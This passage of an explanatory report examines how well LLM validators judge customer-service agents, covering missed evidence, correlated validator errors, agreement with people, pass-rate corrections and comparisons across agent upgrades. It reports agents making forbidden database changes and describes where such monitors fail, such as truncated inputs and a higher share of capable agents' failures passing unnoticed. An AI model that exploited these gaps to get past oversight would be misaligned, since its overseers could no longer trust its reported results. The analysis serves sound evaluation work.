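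GPT-6 Astra did best among models using the same agent software. Its programs accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and 5.4% of invalid ones, a gap of about 62 points. Every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The models wrongly rejected valid solutions most often on tasks like the clinic's, where success depends on the agent's interactions or the resulting state. Their programs accepted an average of only 27.7% of valid solutions on those tasks.

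Most of the false rejections that Yin and colleagues analyzed came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. The program rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that lookup. The model's own tests didn't expose the mistake because its sample solution didn't use the lookup and the model never confirmed that any complete solution could pass.

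More reasoning did little to fix this. Increasing GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high raised its overall score by 0.5 points with one agent program and lowered it by 1.3 with another. Testing the faulty programs on a known correct solution would have exposed many of them. A clinic that asks a model to write a booking check should run the check on several calls that the agent handled correctly, including one where the agent looks up something extra or takes the steps in a different permitted order.

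People make mistakes in such programs too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks but dropped 45 because the original benchmarks' checks were faulty. In 35 of these, the check counted skipped tests as passed.

### Giving the validator more evidence

Missing evidence also led to wrong rejections in a second experiment by Im. GPT-4.1-mini reviewed each database change before the agent could make it. In the strictest version, the agent had two chances to correct a rejected change before the system blocked it and ended the conversation. Without review, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. The reviews didn't significantly reduce either rate.

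In one retail conversation, the reviewer rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status appeared at character 950 of the tool result, but the reviewer's input stopped at character 800. In another conversation, the system had cut the part where the customer proved their identity to shorten the conversation, so the reviewer kept objecting that the customer was unverified. Im didn't measure how many of the wrong rejections were caused by missing information like this.

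In the Qwen2.5-14B tests described earlier, Mohammadi changed the evidence and the question together. A follow-up varied them separately. For faults that left the agent's reply unchanged, the gaps were as follows:

| Evidence | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 0 points | About 0 points |
| Every step | 69 points | 100 points |

Asking the validator for a step-by-step check did not help when it couldn't see the steps. When it could see them, asking for that check closed the rest of the gap. The validator was still weak on invented promises whichever question it was asked, with gaps of only 26 and 18 points.

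Some validators can also look for evidence themselves, using tools to check the environment before they give a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys this approach. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 516 results from web search, office software, file and database tasks. Except in the web search tasks, they restored the environment to its final state so that the validator could inspect it.

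F1 combines precision and recall into a score that is high only when both are high. Giving the validator tools raised F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The best validator without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so tools brought GPT-5-mini close to the stronger model and put DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly ahead of it.

The gains were smallest on databases, the part of the test closest to a booking system. There, GPT-5-mini rose from 65.5 to 67.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 66.3 to 72.7. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad results, a validator that passed everything would score about 67, so looking may have helped GPT-5-mini very little. On presentation slides, GPT-5-mini rose from 45.1 to 76.3.

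More reasoning didn't reliably help here either. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4, 76.0 and 73.8 at low, medium and high effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did about equally well with and without extended reasoning. Giving the validator more turns to use its tools did help, especially when the original limit was low. None of the tasks was a customer-service conversation, so we can't tell from this test how much tools would help a validator check rules about what an agent says.

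### Using several validators

Majority voting can correct errors that vary from one verdict to the next, but not errors that validators share. Im's validator almost always repeated its verdict, so a vote among more runs would have changed little.

Mohammadi ran the validator that checked every step three times on each conversation and took a majority vote. This took about three times as long and brought no measurable improvement. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three checks had flagged anything. Counting a fault if any check flagged it raised the share of invented promises caught from 16% to 36%, but also raised the false alarms among the 100 correct runs from one to two. If 5% of real conversations contained a fault, the additional false alarms would lower precision from 82% to 70%.

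Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) combined nine validators on 1,000 text-labeling items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be likely if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two validators' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

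effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine validators with a correlation of ρ = 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.18 independent validators. Adding more validators with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The correlation may be different for service calls, but a clinic can measure it on its own labeled calls before paying for a panel.

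## How well validators agree with people

In some recent tests, validators and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. Five studies with favorable results tested quite different kinds of judgment. In *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), agents carry out vague requests on a simulated iPhone, using the owner's past activity and asking about anything missing from it. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a model's next reply is the right kind, such as repeating itself when the user asks, "What did you say?" *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) uses spoken conversations and grades only the reply to the last turn. In *PAUSE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), assistants manage a person's health records and appointments. *ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) follows several overlapping goals, such as booking a flight and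 a hotel, through synthetic dialogues.

| Study | What the validator decides | Sample | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Whether a run meets every item on the task's checklist | 100 runs | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| Moore and colleagues | Whether the next reply is of an acceptable kind | 60 replies | 95.0% | 0.90 |
| Gosai and colleagues | Whether a reply meets one yes-or-no requirement | 1,712 grades | 93% for the best validator | 0.77–0.87 for six validators |
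| Chen and colleagues | Whether the agent completed the task | Size not given | 77–87% for four validators | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | The status of each goal, links between goals, and the value of unprompted help | 2,880 decisions from 100 dialogues | 94.0% | Not reported |

In all five studies, the researchers narrowed the question before giving it to the validator. In one task from Ning and colleagues, the user asks the agent to repay a friend for the user's share of their concert tickets. The validator's prompt includes the friend's name, Theo Nguyen, and the amount, $85, so the validator only has to check whether the agent sent $85 to Theo. The validator used by Moore and colleagues picks a label such as "repeat" or "paraphrase" from a fixed list, and a program decides which labels pass. For the spoken conversations, people wrote short requirements for each reply, such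 as "Avoids mentioning leather products". The health-assistant validator gets a list of targets and a summary of a successful run. The ATOD validator chooses from set statuses such as "pending" and "completed".

Narrow questions and reference answers probably help, but they don't guarantee close agreement. Chen and colleagues tested validators that had both, and they still disagreed with people on 13–23% of runs. The weakest, GPT-5-mini, tended to judge a run by itself instead of comparing it with the reference summary. The default validator scored the study's nine agents as completing about a third of the hard tasks on average. If the human-labeled sample was similar, a validator that marked every hard run as failed would have agreed with people on about two-thirds of them.

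Zhang and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because their validator answered two yes-or-no questions about the same 190 unprompted suggestions. It agreed with the human reviewer 95.3% of the time on whether a suggestion had support in the conversation, but only 81.6% of the time on whether it was beneficial. The second question is just as short but leaves more room for opinion. The lower agreement on benefit has little effect on the overall figure of 94.0% because those 190 decisions make up less than 7% of the total. None of the five studies reports scoring the same conversations with and without written criteria, so it is unclear how much the criteria contribute.

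A validator can also agree with a person on pass or fail but disagree about what happened. Moore and colleagues found that their validator and the human annotator chose the same label for 47 of 60 replies but reached the same verdict on 57, because several labels can lead to a pass. In the iPhone tasks, agreement was 95.7% on individual checklist items and 97.0% on whole runs. A run fails if it misses any item, so the validator and a person could disagree about one item and still both fail the run because of another. Even the best agent fully completed only 47.7% of tasks. For an operator who wants to know what to fix, agreement on labels or checklist items is more useful than agreement on the overall verdict.

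In three of the studies (iPrefBench, NC-Bench and ATOD), only one person labeled each item, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. The smaller samples also leave some uncertainty. For 57 matches out of 60, the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 98%. Failures were common in several of these tests, and the NC-Bench sample deliberately included more situations that models often get wrong. In a service where nearly every call goes well, the same percentages would be much weaker evidence that a validator can detect failures.

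### When failures are rare

Suppose the clinic has 100 calls and the agent completed its instructions in 90 of them. The validator gives these verdicts:

| | Reference label: pass | Reference label: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Validator: pass | 89 | 8 |
| Validator: fail | 1 | 2 |

The validator agrees with the reference on 91 calls, only one more than if it had passed every call. It passes 97% of calls and the reference passes 90%, so kappa is:

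E = (0.97 × 0.90) + (0.03 × 0.10) = 0.876

κ = (0.91 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876) ≈ 0.27

The validator catches only 2 of the 10 failures. With so few failures, that rate is uncertain (95% interval 6% to 51%).

Kappa reveals the problem here, but it can vary a lot with the share of calls that are bad. Suppose another validator marks 80% of bad calls and 5% of good ones as failed. If half of all calls are bad, it agrees with the reference on 87.5% of them and kappa is 0.75. If only 2% are bad, agreement rises to 94.7% and kappa falls to 0.36, even though the validator's error rates on good and bad calls haven't changed. The lower kappa reflects a practical problem, since only about a quarter of the calls marked as failed would now be bad.

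AC1, the measure used in TD-Eval, has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

E = 2p(1 − p)

p is the average of the two pass rates. In the clinic's 100 calls, p is 0.935 and E is about 0.12, so AC1 is 0.90. The same validator scores 0.27 on the other measure, and it missed 8 of 10 failures. The counts in the table are more useful than either score.

A study of chatbots for German rheumatology patients shows how this affects a safety check. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) had two rheumatologists rate 100 randomly chosen answers on three-point scales. A validator's safety ratings agreed with theirs at 0.91 and 0.96 on AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales. But the validator gave the lowest safety rating to only 11 of all 6,291 answers. At that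 rate, a random sample of 100 has about a one-in-six chance of including at least one.

The high agreement therefore mostly shows that the validator recognizes safe answers. Both rheumatologists reviewed the 11 flagged answers and considered one potentially unsafe. In that answer, the chatbot said that cortisone could be given under the skin during flares. The rheumatologists did not review all the other answers, so the number of unsafe ones the validator missed is unknown. Wilhelmi and colleagues recommend a separate test with a sample chosen to contain more safety problems.

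### A coach for colonoscopy preparation

Failures were more common in a study of a coach that answers questions about preparing for a colonoscopy, such as what patients may eat. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), language models played both the coach and the patient. Medical raters labeled 252 of the coach's replies, from 50 dialogues, as correct or incorrect. Four validators then judged the same replies. Their prompt included the full preparation instructions and examples of common errors.

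The validators agreed with the raters on 79.0–86.1% of replies, but their published precision in flagging incorrect replies was 0.45–0.63 and their recall was 0.40–0.58. Together, these figures imply that 40 of the 252 replies were incorrect. The figures for Llama fit that total only if its precision and recall are swapped, so the counts below are reconstructed on the assumption that the paper reversed them.

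| Validator | Agreement | Incorrect replies caught (of 40) | Correct replies flagged (of 212) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 25 | 38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.1% | 22 | 27 |
| o3 | 84.5% | 23 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.1% | 23 | 18 |

A validator that passed every reply would have agreed with the raters 84.1% of the time, which is more often than two of the four validators did and nearly as often as another. DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate of the four, missed 17 of the 40 incorrect replies, and its kappa works out to about 0.49.

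Some of DeepSeek-R1's apparent mistakes may be problems with the labels. In one reply, the coach wrongly classed Tylenol as a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug. The model flagged this, but the experts had accepted the reply because the error wouldn't harm the patient. But the model also flagged a few replies that were factually correct.

The validators had the complete instructions but no checklist for each question, so they had to work out which rules applied and whether the coach had left one out. Omissions were the most common kind of error. A clinic's validator has a similar task when it gets the agent's instructions without a list of what the particular call required. Figures from tests with a detailed checklist may therefore overstate how well a validator would do on live calls.

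Kaumenova and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 as a safety filter that replaced any reply it flagged with advice to contact a healthcare provider. The number of errors it removed depended heavily on which model played the coach:

| Coach | Incorrect replies | Caught by the filter | Harmful replies | Caught by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 80 | 53 (66%) | 33 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 23 (44%) | 30 | 12 |
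| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 8 (35%) | 9 | 1 |
| o3 | 15 | 3 (20%) | 10 | 1 |

The better coaches made fewer errors, but the filter caught a smaller share of them, perhaps because the remaining errors were harder to spot. The counts for GPT-4.1 and o3 are small, and all of these models are now old. Still, an operator who has tested a validator on one agent's mistakes should test it again when the agent changes, because it may not catch the same share of a better agent's mistakes.

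### When people disagree with each other

Human labels are less useful as a reference when people often disagree. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) studied hotel and restaurant agents that adapt to a user's personality. Annotators read pairs of conversations and chose the agent that the user would probably have found more satisfying, ignoring whether it completed the task. Two people and two validators, one running on Gemma 4 31B and the other on GPT-5-mini, judged each of 175 pairs.

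| | Agreement between two people | Average agreement between people and validators |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 47.4% (kappa 0.189) | 59.0% (kappa 0.337) |
| Ratings without ties | 65.1% (kappa 0.304) | 76.3% (kappa 0.525) |

People called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while the validators did so for 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. Leaving out ties raises agreement by about 17 points, both between people and validators and among people. Ties therefore help explain why agreement was low overall, but not why people agreed with the validators more than with each other.

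A simpler explanation is that individual ratings are noisy. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular answer 77.5% of the time. Two people would then agree 65.1% of the time (0.775² + 0.225²). A validator that always picked the popular answer would agree with a person 77.5% of the time, close to the 76.3% in the study. The validator may therefore just be following the majority view consistently, and the result doesn't show that it judges satisfaction better than people do.

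A similar comparison could overstate how well the colonoscopy validators do relative to people. The medical raters agreed with each other on 82% of replies, while DeepSeek-R1 agreed with their combined label on 86%. Combining several people's labels removes some of the noise, so a fair test would measure how often the validator and an additional person each agree with the same combined label.

As with coherence, a validator's average over many conversations can be useful for judging satisfaction. But the annotators were not the users and might have had different preferences. A preferred agent can also score worse on other measures. The agent that adapted to the user's behavior won 60% of its comparisons with the standard agent and lost 35%, but its average truthfulness score was lower (4.61 out of 5, compared with 4.71).

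Im's two reviewers disagreed about policy compliance, so low agreement isn't limited to matters of taste. Even when people agree with each other, a validator may not agree with them. The two rheumatologists' AC2 was at least 0.60 on all six scales, including whether an answer was ready to give to a patient. The validator's agreement with them on that scale was only 0.48 and 0.50. It gave the top rating to 21.9% of all answers, while the rheumatologists gave it to 93% and 86% of their sample. Its agreement with them on how difficult the patient's question was came to just 0.15 and 0.19. Disagreement between the rheumatologists can't explain most of the gap between their ratings and the validator's, so the validator needs work.

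### What a validation report should contain

A validation report should first state how many conversations people labeled, which agent held them, and how the researchers chose them. A random sample represents ordinary calls but may include very few bad ones. If 5% of the clinic's calls are bad, a random sample of 200 will contain about 10 bad calls. If the validator catches 8 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is 49% to 94%. Catching 80 of 100 would narrow the interval to 71–87%, but the clinic would need about 2,000 random calls to find 100 bad ones.

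The clinic can save work by adding calls that are more likely to contain failures, such as those with a tool error. It shouldn't add only calls that the validator failed, because these can't reveal failures the validator missed. The report should give the number of calls from each source, since adding failures changes the agreement rate, kappa and precision. The clinic will also need these numbers to correct its overall pass rate.

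People should label the conversations without seeing the validator's verdicts. The rheumatologists finished their ratings before the validator ran, and the annotator for Moore and colleagues didn't look at the validator's labels. At least two people should independently label the same conversations, or a large share of them, and the report should give their level of agreement from before they discussed the labels. The clinic should also test the validator on conversations it didn't use to write the prompt. Wilhelmi and colleagues refined their prompts using the rheumatologists' ratings and then measured agreement on the same 100 answers, which may have made the validator look better than it would on new ones.

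Confidence intervals have to account for judgments that come from the same conversation. The 252 colonoscopy replies came from only 50 conversations, so they provide less independent evidence than replies from 252 separate conversations would. One solution is to resample whole conversations at random, with replacement, many times and measure how much the result varies.

Finally, the report should give the counts for each criterion. Here is an invented example for three of the clinic's instructions, based on 200 calls chosen to include many failures. "Caught" and "missed" refer to calls in which the agent broke the instruction. The other two counts refer to calls in which the agent followed it.

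| Instruction | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Correctly passed | Catch rate (95% interval) | Kappa between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for the date of birth first | 18 | 2 | 3 | 177 | 90% (70–97%) | 0.95 |
| 3. Read the cancellation rule word for word | 31 | 29 | 4 | 136 | 52% (39–64%) | 0.93 |
| 4. Ask one question per turn | 40 | 10 | 30 | 120 | 80% (67–89%) | 0.45 |

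Across the three instructions, the validator agrees with the reference 87% of the time, but the clinic can't tell from that figure what to fix. People almost always agree on whether the agent read the cancellation rule word for word, yet the validator misses nearly half of the violations. The clinic should use a text search for that instruction instead. People often disagree on whether the agent kept to the one-question limit, so the clinic should define what counts as one question before changing the validator.

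## What human labels add to a pass rate

Suppose the clinic's validator passes 80% of 5,000 calls. The clinic wants to know a different number, the share of calls in which the agent completed its instructions. The verdicts alone can't supply it, for these reasons:

1. By the clinic's standard, each call is either complete or failed. Let p be the share of complete calls.
2. The validator passes some share of the complete calls, called the true positive rate (TPR), and some share of the failed calls, called the false positive rate (FPR). "Positive" means a pass here, so the FPR is the share of bad calls that the validator misses.
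3. The passes come from both groups, so the judged pass rate q is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).
4. Without labels, the clinic observes only q, and one equation can't determine three unknowns.

A pass rate of 0.80 is therefore consistent with very different agents. If the TPR is 0.95 and the FPR is 0.40, p is 0.73. If the TPR is 0.98 and the FPR is 0.75, p is 0.22. If the clinic knows only that the validator passes good calls at least as often as bad ones, p could be anything from 0 to 1. Judging five million calls would estimate q very precisely but wouldn't narrow that range.

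### Correcting the pass rate

If the clinic knows the two error rates, it can solve the equation for p. Subtracting FPR from both sides gives q − FPR = (TPR − FPR) × p, so:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, known as Youden's index or J, is the same difference between failure rates used earlier to identify the over-strict and over-lenient validators.

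*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether an uncorrected pass rate is too high or too low depends on how many tasks the agent completes. If a validator passes 90% of completed tasks (TPR 0.90) and 30% of uncompleted ones (FPR 0.30), the pass rate is too high for agents that complete less than 75% of their tasks and too low for agents that complete more. An agent that completes 50% gets a pass rate of 60%, and one that completes 90% gets 84%, so a difference of 40 points shrinks to 24.

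The clinic has to estimate the TPR and FPR from labeled calls, which adds uncertainty. Leaving out small adjustments for small samples, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here, n is the number of judged calls, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labeled failed and complete calls. If the clinic has 100 of each, the validator with error rates of 0.95 and 0.40 gives a completion rate of 73%, with a 95% interval of 65% to 80%. The one with 0.98 and 0.75 gives 22%, with an interval of 0% to 51%. The second interval is wider because the formula divides by a much smaller J. Judging more calls would barely narrow either interval, since most of the uncertainty comes from the labeled calls.

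The correction can't be computed if the validator passes every call, because q, TPR and FPR are then all 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. *Catching One in Five* points this out for the ordering agent, whose gate flagged none of the confirmed defects. No formula can recover the defects from identical verdicts, because they contain no information about which calls are bad.

### Labeling a random sample

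The clinic could also use its 200 labels on a random sample of calls and report the share that people judged complete. For an agent that completes 73% of calls, this estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 8 for the correction, and needs no assumptions about the validator. The correction also requires 100 failed calls, and the clinic would have to label about 370 random calls to find them.

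Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches, assuming the same number of labels and unlimited judged calls. Their formula implies that, if the validator is equally accurate on good and bad calls, the correction can do better only if that accuracy is above about 85%. At 90% accuracy, it does better only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven validators they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

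Prediction-powered inference uses the random sample and the validator together. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes a tuned version called PPI++ as:

estimate = share complete in the sample + λ × (pass rate on all calls − pass rate on the sample)

Suppose reviewers find that 70% of the sampled calls are complete. The validator passes 76% of the sampled calls but 80% of all calls, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many bad ones. With λ = 0.68, the estimate rises to 0.70 + 0.68 × (0.80 − 0.76) = 0.73. In a random sample, the difference in brackets is zero on average, so a poor validator doesn't bias the estimate. PPI++ chooses λ to make the interval as narrow as possible, and λ falls towards zero if the verdicts are uninformative.

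The table shows the approximate 95% margins for the two validators from the start of this section, each with 200 labels and 5,000 judged calls.

| Method | TPR 0.95, FPR 0.40 | TPR 0.98, FPR 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 73% ± 8 points | 22% ± 29 points |
| Human labels alone | 73% ± 6 points | 22% ± 6 points |
| PPI++ | 73% ± 5 points | 22% ± 6 points |

The better validator makes 200 labels worth about 320. The other makes them worth about 212.

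The clinic might be able to reuse the Rogan–Gladen correction, whereas PPI++ needs new labels for each agent. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the share of bad calls changes, as long as the TPR and FPR stay the same. A clinic that releases a new version every month would prefer to label calls once, but an upgrade can also change the TPR and FPR.

### Comparing two versions of an agent

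If a validator has the same TPR and FPR for both versions, the difference in pass rates has the right sign but shrinks by a factor of J. If the error rates differ, Li expresses the result as follows:

judged difference = J for the old version × true difference + δ

δ = (change in TPR) × p for the new version + (change in FPR) × (1 − p for the new version)

Suppose both versions of the clinic's agent complete 70% of calls, and the validator's TPR is 0.95 for both. The new version's failures sound more convincing, so the FPR rises from 0.40 to 0.60. Then δ is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, and the new version looks 6 points better when it isn't. If the clinic corrects the new pass rate with the old error rates, it divides this error by the old J of 0.55, and the false improvement grows to 11 points.

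A validator's error rate can differ between two versions of an agent even when the agent's name is hidden, because the validator reads different conversations. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents in which three validators recognized 84–88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but 18–48% among the longest. An upgrade that makes conversations longer could therefore lower the pass rate even if the agent completes just as many tasks.

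Fiedler found a similar problem with exam questions. On biology, one validator's J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3, and using one calibration for both models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and an interval for the difference. Sharing a calibration is not defensible if the interval excludes zero, and may still be wrong if it includes zero. This check needs labels for both models, so it requires much of the labeling that sharing was meant to avoid.

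When some kinds of call have no labels, it may only be possible to give a range for the success rate. In an example by Ameur and colleagues, the runs that the labels cover contribute 44.5 percentage points to the success rate. The other 20% of runs could all have failed or all have succeeded, so the true rate lies between 44.5% and 64.5%. Assuming that the validator was as accurate on those runs as on short ones gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the range.

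### Evidence from real upgrades

Li tested how much these errors matter in practice. The main dataset covers 35 coding agents and 250 software issues, and tests provide the reference labels. Before collecting verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of versions to compare, such as agents running on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Three validators, GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged nearly all the patches. Comparing the 20 pairs under each validator gave 60 comparisons.

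Without correction, the validators' estimates of the difference between versions were off by 3.8 points on average. This is fairly accurate, but half of the real differences were smaller than 5 points. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, the validator's interval showed an improvement that the software tests could not confirm. One change to Claude Sonnet 4.5's setup changed the share of solved issues by −0.4 points (95% interval −5.2 to +4.4), while two validators' judgments showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. No validator's interval showed an improvement when the version was significantly worse.

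Correcting the new version's pass rate with the old version's error rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The validators' median J was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction greatly magnified any change in their errors. It also magnified sampling noise, but that explains only part of the increase. When Li simulated validators whose errors didn't depend on the version, reusing the calibration multiplied the error by about 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The increase also varied by validator. The error for Claude Opus 5.5, which judged only part of the dataset because of an outage, rose from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

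On the same issues, the validators accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half. Li found the same tendency in eight agents built with different software. These results fit the colonoscopy study, where a safety filter caught a smaller share of the better coaches' errors. They don't prove that greater capability causes the extra false passes, but an operator should still expect the FPR to rise after upgrading the agent.

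The clearest reversal came from customer service. Two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, each attempted 155 of τ-bench's tasks four times. In retail, the final-state check passed 71% of Claude's conversations and 62% of GPT-4o's. When GPT-6 Sol judged the conversations instead, GPT-4o came out 17.8 points ahead (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1).

The policy tells agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. Across both domains, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited this rule in 31.7% of those rejections. It never cited the rule when it rejected GPT-4o's successes. Without the rejections that cited the rule, GPT-6 Sol's rejection rate for Claude's successes would fall from about 90% to 61%, compared with 68% for GPT-4o's. GPT-6 Sol might have rejected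 some of those conversations for other reasons, but the rule could account for the whole gap between the two agents' rejection rates.

Li treats the final-state check as the reference, so GPT-6 Sol's ranking counts as an error. An operator who requires every written instruction to be followed might reach the opposite conclusion, since Claude did break the rule. The clinic therefore has to choose its standard before it labels any calls, because no correction can fix a pass rate that measures something else.

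*GAUGE* shows how good overall rankings can hide these problems. It compared 25 agent setups on τ²-bench, and its main validator's ranking closely matched the final-state ranking (correlation 0.94). But among pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 points, the validator ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time (95% interval 12% to 50%), compared with 0.9% for pairs with wider differences. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) gives an example with web agents, where expert labels put Claude first and labels from a GPT-4o-mini validator put GPT-4o first.

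PPI++ avoids the bias by using labels from both versions, but a validator saves little labeling when the versions are close. When Li simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, the interval for the difference was 14.9 points wide with test results alone and 14.2 with PPI++, or 5% narrower. With λ fixed at 1 instead of tuned, the interval widened to 19.8 points. Two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so only the tasks where they differ show which is better, and the validators were less accurate on those tasks.

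### Alternatives to human labels

A final-state check can label the outcome of every call, which is one reason operators reasonably object to paying for human labels. But it can't detect whether the agent followed instructions that leave no trace in the database. If 85% of the calls that required a booking have a correct one, at most 85% of those calls are complete, and people still have to find out how much lower the true figure is.

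Researchers can also generate synthetic conversations with known errors. For *SIT-Eval*, Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026) generated 500 tutoring dialogues in which a language model played a student who, for example, asked for the answer or got distracted. Another copy of the model played the tutor, with instructions to follow the rules in half of its replies and break them in the other half, so the researchers knew the intended label for each reply. Three experts checked 100 of the dialogues and found problems with 0.85% of the items.

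The validator was right on 84.4% of 3,145 judgments. Its accuracy ranged from 72% on whether the tutor adapted its explanation to 100% on one rule about emotional support. It made 2.36 times as many errors that were too strict as errors that were too lenient. Each kind of student behavior was equally likely, so the test covered rare situations that a random sample of real lessons might miss. The clinic could use the same method to test what its validator does when a patient refuses to give a date of birth.

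However, these error rates come from synthetic dialogues. Mussabayev and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated students change behavior abruptly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the student, the tutor and the validator. An agent told to break a rule may also break it more obviously than one that breaks it by mistake. Suppose the clinic's validator misses 15% of planted errors but 40% of real ones. With a pass rate of 80% and a TPR of 0.95, a correction based on the planted errors would give a completion rate of 81%, while one based on the real errors would give 73%. Synthetic tests are an easy way to reject a bad validator, but they can't measure its error rates on a real agent.

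An alternative is to use several validators, which can make labels unnecessary. Two validators produce four combinations of verdicts, whose shares must add up to 1, so the clinic observes three independent numbers. But it has five unknowns (p and two error rates for each validator). Three validators produce eight combinations and therefore seven independent numbers, which matches the seven unknowns. Ameur and colleagues show that the clinic can then solve for p if every validator is better than chance and their errors are independent given the true status of the conversation.

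Real validators often make the same mistakes, and we can't tell from their verdicts alone how much this shifts the estimated pass rate. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the label-free method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the validators' errors became more dependent on one another. The average error stayed at or below 1 point for a method that used human labels on a random 10% of runs.

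Averaging validators' scores or having them vote has mixed results. In *GAUGE*, averaging four validators still chose the worse agent in 27 of 87 close pairs, the same as the best single validator. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were too close to separate cut the error rate to 14.8%, but left at least half of the close pairs unranked. In Li's customer-service test, requiring three of four validators to pass a conversation reduced the retail comparison error to 0.5 points because the validators' errors partly cancelled out. On the coding agents, a majority vote had an error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the average single validator. An operator needs human labels to know whether combining validators helps in their case.

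Human reviewers also make mistakes, which affect the estimate in the same way as a validator's. If reviewers pass 98% of complete calls and 10% of failed ones, an agent with a true rate of 73% will appear to have a rate of 74%. This error is small because those reviewers are accurate. It would probably be larger where reviewers often disagree, as they do about some policies.

The question reviewers are asked also matters. When three people rated how satisfied the customer would be in 150 of *GAUGE*'s conversations, the agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfactory. The failure rate across the whole sample was 57.3%, so the ratings were almost useless for identifying completed tasks. Reviewers should therefore judge whether the agent completed the task rather than how satisfied the customer would be.

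### A worked audit

Suppose the clinic is deciding whether to replace its current agent with a new version. It runs both agents on the same 1,000 test scenarios. The validator passes 86% of the new agent's calls and 78% of the old agent's, an apparent improvement of 8 percentage points.

The clinic draws 200 scenarios at random. It then draws another 100 from the 700 in which the validator passed both calls, because any failures there are ones the validator missed. Reviewers read both calls for each chosen scenario in shuffled order, along with the tool results. They don't see which agent handled each call or what the validator decided. They mark each instruction separately, then decide whether the call is complete.

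Here are the invented results. For simplicity, the random sample contains exactly 20% of each group.

| Validator's verdicts | Scenarios | Labeled | Both agents completed | Only the new agent | Only the old agent | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both | 700 | 240 | 168 | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Passed only the new agent | 160 | 32 | 10 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Passed only the old agent | 80 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
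| Failed both | 60 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The clinic labeled a larger share of the first group, so it has to weight each group by its size among the 1,000 scenarios. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about any uneven sampling. The difference between the new and old agents is:

0.70 × (12 − 36)/240 + 0.16 × (16 − 2)/32 + 0.08 × (1 − 9)/16 + 0.06 × (1 − 1)/12 = −0.04

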